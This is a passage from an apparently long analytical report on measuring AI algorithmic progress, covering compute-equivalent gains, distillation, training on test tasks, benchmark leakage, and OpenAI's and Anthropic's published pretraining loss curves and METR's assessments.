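That reply weakens the case for a severe bottleneck. Automated researchers at a leading company would have a constant but enormous amount of compute. The compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP is enough for a thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' results also show that the most important scale-dependent innovation was easy to see in tiny models, since the modern transformer already had a 7.9-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP. The correction to model size and data is a better example for Josephson's argument.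 It reduced the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and the original advice was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small.

Tillman thinks scale-dependence could make self-accelerating research either less or more likely. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates imply, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But if each increase in compute makes new methods discoverable, past rates don't reliably predict what researchers would find at a scale nobody has explored. AI systems that took over research when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have noticed at 10^27.

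## Data, post-training and abilities that more compute would not buy

A better optimizer does the same training with fewer operations, so the compute it saves is a natural measure of its value. Giving a model a web browser, training it on expert-written solutions or letting it reason for an extra minute improves what it can do without making its pretraining more efficient. FLOP are a less natural unit for these gains, and a forecaster has to decide how to convert them.

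### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a conversion called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to improve a model as much as some enhancement does. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score, p.
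2. Add the enhancement and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the plain model would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers ran no experiments of their own and took the scores from other papers, so they could often give only a lower bound on the CEG. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the best one. The smaller model with the verifier scored higher than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was above 26.

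Other estimates used a fitted curve. Training a verifier on feedback about each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, raised a math score by 8 points. About 200 times more pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Enhancement | CEG | Extra training compute | Cost of running the model |
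|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and math, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several reasoning tests | None | 10-fold |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on math | 0.05% | 200-fold |
| InstructGPT (tuning on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900 in human ratings, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

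InstructGPT's CEG of 3,900 comes from human ratings, and its developers had trained it to please human raters. More pretraining would have helped with almost everything, so the figure does not mean that InstructGPT was as useful as a model trained with 3,900 times more compute.

A high CEG can also mean that extra compute barely improves the plain model. The figure for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size, so scaling up looked less effective than it should have. With a different family of models, Davidson and colleagues got CEGs of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of math questions, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, so the formula gave 0.05, an estimate they called meaningless.

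### What reasoning models changed

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, applied the same method to o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, and used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times more pretraining compute to match o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

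Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking switched on and off, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. That split probably overstates the contribution of training. Even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half attributed to training came from using more compute on each answer.

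The gain was uneven. Reasoning models did far better on competition math but hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken. Scores did not improve on about a tenth of the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can on most benchmarks, so the gain on ordinary work is probably smaller.

It is also unclear how to convert a step like this into a yearly rate. Counting a tenfold gain only in the year it arrived gives a rate of tenfold a year, while spreading it over six years gives about 1.5-fold a year.

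Post-training was cheap in 2023, when fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. By 2025 it had grown enough to change how companies divided their budgets. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Companies publish so little about post-training compute that Epoch AI could not estimate a reliable trend for it in 2026.

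### Costs that the training count leaves out

Longer reasoning shifts some compute from training to use. Suppose model A takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP to answer a question. Model B gets the same benchmark score with 10^24 FLOP of training, but it reasons ten times as long and uses 10^15 FLOP per answer. Measured by training compute, F_b has fallen tenfold. After ten billion answers, however, the two models have used the same total compute, and beyond that point B's total is higher.

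A reader raised this objection to MIRI's catch-up estimate, in which many of the later models had reasoning training. Scher replied that adopting a better kind of training is ordinary algorithmic progress, just as adopting the transformer was. He conceded that the comparison may be improper if the newer models merely trade training compute for run-time compute. This trade also matters for AGI because F_AGI counts only training compute, so a company could have enough to train AGI but still lack the chips to run many copies of it.

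Distillation also hides the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when distillation saves compute. They found that it does so only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of student training that grows with the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low.

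The saving therefore depends on how many students share the teacher. If there are n of them, each one really costs

C_student + C_teacher/n

In an invented example, a teacher model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, each student model takes 10^24, and ordinary training would take 10^25 to match a student. A database that records only the student's compute will show a tenfold saving. If the teacher's compute is divided among 100 students, the true saving is fivefold. If there is only one student, the developer has used about ten times as much compute as ordinary training would have taken.

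Distillation may also explain why models have become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, it attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of this comes from distilling ever better large models (teachers) into small ones (students). A commenter objected that distillation helps only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that a 40-billion-parameter student with a new teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter student with an older one, so each better teacher lowers the cost again. If he is right, running costs will keep falling only as long as developers pay to train better teachers.

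### Byrnes's breakdown

The threefold figure for running costs is close to two estimates for training. Ho and colleagues found about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold. Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence, because the three figures measure different things. In the February 2026 revision of his post, he sorts progress since 2018 into five categories.

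| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimizers, mixture of experts | At most about 10-fold, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning |
| Longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Less precise numbers, keeping chips busy | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, then a ceiling |
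| Data | Expert-written solutions, text from larger models | Important, but he has no general figure |
| Changes that are not really about efficiency | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Does not apply |

A tenfold improvement since 2018 is only about 30% a year, and Byrnes doubts that the other categories add up to a lasting exponential trend. Optimization cannot sustain one, because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. He attributes Ho and colleagues' figure to the advantage of transformers growing in larger training runs.

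Byrnes finds Amodei's figure more puzzling. Amodei described frequent small savings, some of about twofold and an occasional one of about tenfold. Byrnes takes this to imply a saving of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but training still takes as many FLOP as before, and a forecaster has already counted the new chips. This criticism depends on how one reads Amodei, who gave fourfold as the current rate and thought progress had been slower in 2020.

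As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000, so the price fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimization and 8-fold from data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, by 40-fold together, or 1.7-fold a year. The learning algorithms alone reduce it about 1.26-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's result but below the 1.6-fold that Gundlach estimated from the speedrun. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

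One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* used data from published models to argue that Byrnes had misjudged the sizes of the contributions. Utilisation in large training runs was 30% in 2019 and 39% in 2025, and never above 55% in between, so the commenter concluded that optimization had contributed about 2-fold, not 20-fold. The commenter also listed fifteen methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated the saving from the Muon optimizer alone at about 2-fold. Byrnes accepted much of this. He now describes optimization as work that keeps utilisation from falling as the number of chips grows, and he raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

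The commenter's most striking evidence was a comparison of three model families on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. None of the three used distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its published method obviously explained the difference. If unpublished know-how can cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, a list of known innovations will miss a lot of progress.

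Byrnes replied that the difference could just as well come from data. Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the collection used for the other two. The comparison cannot separate the effects of data and know-how. It is also poor evidence of a trend, because the oldest model family was the most efficient. It does show how much developers differ. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold difference equals about two years of progress, which supports Whitfill's criticism of the statistical estimates.

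### Data aimed at the test

According to Epoch AI, the AI researcher Beren Millidge has made the best case that most measured progress comes from data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, tailored to the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, a company that sells such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. Patel and Han also attributed most of the gain in their small-scale experiments to data.

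If the data resemble the test, the gain may not extend far beyond it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined this with 56 base models, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They fitted the formula

score = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which more compute starts to help, and a is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and measured the lead again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K, a test of school math.

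| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same lead after all models had practised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of older models that had practised over older models that had not | 8.6 | 22.3 |

After practice, the newer models' lead was no longer statistically significant. Practice alone raised older models' scores by about as much as the newer models' original lead. Newer models had no lead on HellaSwag in its usual format, but one appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, not at the common sense that HellaSwag tests.

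A researcher who measured F_b on MMLU over this period would have recorded real progress on MMLU. But a developer could have achieved most of that progress by giving an old model a little practice, so it is weak evidence that F_AGI fell. The result concerns base models, mostly with less than 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and does not cover the long reasoning that came later. Practice still has some value for AGI, which would have to solve math problems too.

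How much of the progress carries over to AGI depends on what improved. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. A better learning algorithm should therefore reduce F_b and F_AGI together, and R would stay roughly constant. A large collection of solved math problems reduces F_b for math but may do little for anything else, so R would rise.

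Forethought judges that what models learn through reinforcement learning still carries over to new tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, even automating AI research may require companies to build practice material for most parts of the job. AGI would then need data for thousands of occupations, and F_AGI does not include the work of collecting it. That work need not take very long, since Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in an occupation, if their employers agreed.

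Improving training data may also become harder. So far, companies have done this mainly by drawing on what human experts already know. Once the data are as good as the best experts can make them, developers will have to create better data another way, for instance by letting models think for a long time about each example. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not to stop it. A forecaster who extends the past rate of algorithmic progress beyond human level is assuming that progress will not slow.

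### Leaked test questions

Developers can legitimately train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, and probably can't avoid it, but they shouldn't train it on the test questions themselves. They may do so by accident when they collect text from the web. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared how well GPT-3 and other models did on test sets released before and after the models' training data was collected. Allowing for differences in difficulty, the models did surprisingly better on the older sets. On classification tasks that could not have leaked into the training data, they seldom clearly beat a rule of always giving the most common answer.

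Other evidence suggests that exact copies matter less. *DataComp-LM* (2024) searched a large training set for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, removed the matches and retrained a model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores did not fall. But a search for matching text misses reworded questions, so any effect they have on scores would remain. *Soft contamination* treats such rewordings as a source of "shallow generalization", in which a model also improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

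Leakage distorts a rate of progress only if it changes over time. If every model gains 5 points from it, comparisons between old and new models are hardly affected. Leakage probably grows, because benchmarks spread further across the web as they age, and Scher accepted this as a limitation of MIRI's estimate. On GPQA Diamond, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points, so if leakage added even 3 points a year, it would look like algorithmic progress of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8-fold, a year.

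### When no amount of compute is enough

The compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute the old method would need to reach the new score, and sometimes no amount would be enough. Suppose a plain model's score is

60 × (1 − (10^20/C)^(1/4))

The plain model's score approaches 60 as compute grows but never reaches it. With 10^24 FLOP, the plain model scores 54. An enhancement that raises the score to 59.4 has a CEG of 10,000, because the plain model would need 10^28 FLOP to match it. An enhancement that raises it to 59.94 has a CEG of 100 million. At 60 or above, the CEG is infinite or undefined, even though 60 is only slightly better than 59.94.

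Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions, store notes and run code. One agent built on GPT-4 planned chemical syntheses and carried them out with laboratory robots. A bare language model cannot do this at any size, so they gave no CEG for the agent and suggested comparing agents with one another. Even when a CEG is finite, the training run it implies may be impossible. Epoch AI notes that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, and that filling the gap with synthetic data would probably change the scaling curve.

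Davidson's forecasting framework assumes that F_AGI(2020) is finite. This is easier to accept because his definition gives the experts several years to experiment. With enough compute, they might have discovered how to train reasoning models, or even imitated evolution, which Cotra estimated would take 10^41 FLOP. But the more they have to invent, the less F_AGI(2020) describes the methods of 2020. Compute also would not have given them recordings of expert work that nobody had made.

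If F_AGI(2020) is infinite, then A_AGI is infinite as soon as any method makes AGI possible, and effective compute measured in 2020 FLOP has no finite target. Forecasters could still use the condition C(t) ≥ F_AGI(t), which involves only the methods of year t. But they could not get F_AGI(t) by reducing a 2020 figure by a fixed factor each year, because an infinite requirement divided by any fixed factor is still infinite.

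Davidson discusses a less extreme case, a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a 1,000-fold increase does with current methods. Suppose this paradigm brings an advance worth ten orders of magnitude of effective compute on the old scale. Each doubling on the new scale is worth three orders of magnitude on the old one, so the same advance is worth 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten, on the new scale. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who measures progress on one scale and the distance to AGI on the other will be wrong by nine orders of magnitude.

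## Pretraining loss curves published by AI companies

Most measurements of algorithmic progress come from small experiments or from outsiders' guesses about large models. OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss for its own large models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic replied with its own on 4 December. Each company measured how well its base models predict a fixed body of its own code. Because that code is private, developers can't have collected it from the web by accident, as they can with public benchmark questions.

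But neither company said how much compute it used to train each model. The curves show the loss each company had reached at each date, while F_b is the compute needed to reach a given loss.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's data cover 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, ending with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 to 2.1.

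Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the single, simple process of training a model to compress a very large body of text. If so, progress in compression is the best single guide to where AI is going. He wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

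Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked when the graph came out. A forecaster who wants to use a loss of 0.7 as a milestone toward AGI therefore has little to rely on except Pachocki's expectation.

### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, who made the biological anchors estimate, now works at METR. She and two colleagues fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 7.1 times faster afterwards, by about 0.156 a year. With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR later gave a range of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

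Standard scaling laws imply that the fall in loss should slow instead. In the law L = E + k/C^s, multiplying compute by a constant factor each year shrinks the excess loss, L − E, by a constant fraction, so loss falls by a smaller amount each year. Suppose that E is 0.5 (an arbitrary figure), that 1/s is 6.5, as in the Direct Approach, and that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Starting from 0.90, an excess of 0.40, loss falls by 0.14 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

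The same constants can be used to estimate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed slopes. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires only a 1.4-fold increase in effective compute, while a fall of 0.156 requires a 25-fold increase. The slow period looks more surprising than the fast one because, on these assumptions, the fivefold yearly growth in compute for the industry's largest training runs should have lowered loss by about 0.09 in a year even without better algorithms.

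A simple explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those two years of ordinary human research and then scale up quickly on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

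OpenAI's data fit this reading fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The later GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the drop in loss in 2026 only recovered a level that OpenAI had reached with a larger model in early 2025.

Any extrapolation of the curve depends heavily on which of these readings is used. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI had a model at 0.76 by November 2026, so loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. The table shows how long loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window.

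| Rate assumed | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.041 | 20 months |
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 38 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is a better guide than the first, because OpenAI can work through a backlog of delayed research only once. Pachocki expects progress closer to the first row or faster. He thinks AI could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

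Some of the bend may also come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.9, or about 1.01. GPT-4o would have to be considerably better than GPT-4 to show the same loss. Correcting for this would then show more progress before 2026 and make the bend less sharp.

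The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code, so a test made of code would exaggerate how much they have improved. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the concern about code. It measures the loss of publicly available models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, so the type of text made little difference for these models, though OpenAI's may differ.

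### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

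Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and its own units. Repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code, so the same model could have a loss of 0.7 on one company's files and 1.0 on another's. Slopes also depend on the units. If one tokenizer packs 10% more text into each token, every yearly fall in loss looks about 10% larger. The ratio between a company's slopes before and after a bend doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel.

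METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR's partial explanation is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had stalled and then caught up. But neither this explanation nor gw's account of OpenAI's delays can explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster too.

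Kaplan accepts loss as a good research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes them:

- Loss misses much of what makes models capable, especially the gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can make its loss look worse without making its model weaker.
- If only pretraining is limited, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

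Because loss is easy to game, it can also be a misleading measure of capability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to some of the text, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Companies have little reason to game loss while it is only a research tool. If a legal or voluntary limit depended on it, later points on the curve would be less trustworthy than earlier ones. Kaplan still considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

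### Equal loss and unequal ability

The clearest evidence for Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning comes from models with nearly the same loss. Anthropic compares them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
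| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models, on Anthropic's own test | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though their losses differ by 0.002. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

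The table also allows a rough conversion between score and loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. If pretraining explained all 10 points, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would be equivalent to a fall in loss of about 0.06, which would have taken almost three years at OpenAI's pre-2026 rate of 0.022 a year. The true figures are probably higher, since some of GPT-4.5's 10 points presumably came from better post-training.

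Ivanov tried to measure this effect across many models instead of a few pairs. He fitted a formula to 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. He corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers, and the formula explains 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best publicly available reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (35 to 75%) happened without any fall in loss.

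A forecaster who measures only the compute needed to reach a fixed loss would miss that half. In Ivanov's formula, later models reach an old index score with a worse base model because their post-training is better. So the compute needed to reach a fixed index score falls faster than the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, as long as the extra post-training takes little compute. Ivanov isn't sure that this result applies to the leading companies' models. His fit is also open to Whitfill's objection, because developers with better base models may also be better at post-training.

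### Why the capability indexes did not bend

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change of trend in 2026, according to a METR research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. If loss fell seven times faster that year, one might expect capability to have sped up as well.

The change in loss was large enough that an effect should be visible. If only 3 of GPT-4.5's 10 extra points came from its lower loss, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 17 points a year. Assuming a point means about the same on both indexes, that is as much as the whole frontier trend Epoch AI had measured, 16.6 points a year. Either other sources of progress contributed almost nothing in 2026, or the same fall in loss now added fewer points than before.

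The METR note suggests that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, separately from how well they predict a single token. Reasoning training improves the first ability and hardly affects loss. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models, and neither index limits how many tokens a model can write. Progress could then have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly from lower loss in 2026, while the index rose steadily throughout. The note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

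Earlier evidence fits the first half of that explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found that three sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that these models then improved two to three times faster than other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI found no speedup on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. One would expect reasoning training to help least on a test that restricts what models can do while answering, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

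The note's explanation could be tested in the same way. If it is right, scores on tests that allow very short answers should have improved faster in 2026, when loss began to fall faster.

The timing also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread begun that year, splits the index by developer. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, only later, rather than from AI speeding up AI research. The industry-wide trend can therefore stay straight while individual companies speed up at different times and take turns in the lead.

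### Why a loss curve does not separate compute from algorithms

Better algorithms and more compute lower loss in the same way. In terms of effective compute, A × C, the scaling law becomes

L = E + k/(A × C)^s

A and C appear only as a product. Comparing two models with losses L1 and L2 gives the growth in effective compute:

(A2 × C2) / (A1 × C1) = ((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/s)

GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, and OpenAI's later model has a loss of 0.76. With 1/s = 6.5 as before, the result depends heavily on E, the minimum loss, which is unknown. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of the measure.

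| Assumed E | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 18-fold |
| 0.6 | 65-fold |

The exponent is also uncertain, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to internet text rather than OpenAI's code. With E at 0.5, the exponent implies that GPT-4.5 had only about 1.6 times the effective compute of GPT-4o, which seems very little for a much larger model. If loss on this test falls more slowly with compute than the exponent implies, the figures in the table are too low.

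Even if OpenAI published E and s, the split would remain unknown. Suppose that effective compute grew 18-fold.

| Change in training compute | Implied gain from algorithms and data |
|---|---|
| 18-fold increase | None |
| 5-fold increase | 3.6-fold |
| No change | 18-fold |
| 10-fold decrease | 180-fold |

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is just as ambiguous. If GPT-5.2's base model reached the same loss as GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, the compute needed for that loss fell at least tenfold in under three years, even though the curve shows almost no progress over that period. If it took as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI may have made hardly any progress in pretraining efficiency. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis to resolve this ambiguity.

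To turn the curve into a compute-to-threshold series, a company would have to publish the training compute of each base model, including the compute used for teacher models and for generating synthetic text. It would also have to publish the losses of smaller models trained with each year's methods, which developers already train to plan their large runs. Suppose the smaller models showed that the methods of 2023 needed 2×10^25 FLOP to reach a loss of 0.90 and those of 2026 needed 5×10^23. F_b would have fallen 40-fold in three years, or 3.4-fold a year, and calculating this would not require knowing E. Other companies could then repeat the measurement on one shared set of unseen text, with loss counted per character so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison.

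The only figure of this kind Anthropic has released so far is that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less, and that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

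An upper limit on training compute for most of a year's models affects outside estimates, though it is not enough to check Kaplan's claim. Suppose a statistical study estimates that a 2026 model used 3×10^26 FLOP when the true figure is 5×10^25, but has the right figure for the 2024 model it is compared with. The newer model would look six times less efficient than it is, and a true rate of progress of 7.3-fold a year over the two years would appear as 3-fold. The errors would cancel if outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's older models by as much, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they did.

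Much of the missing evidence probably exists inside the companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included.

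METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen all the evidence, thought much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.
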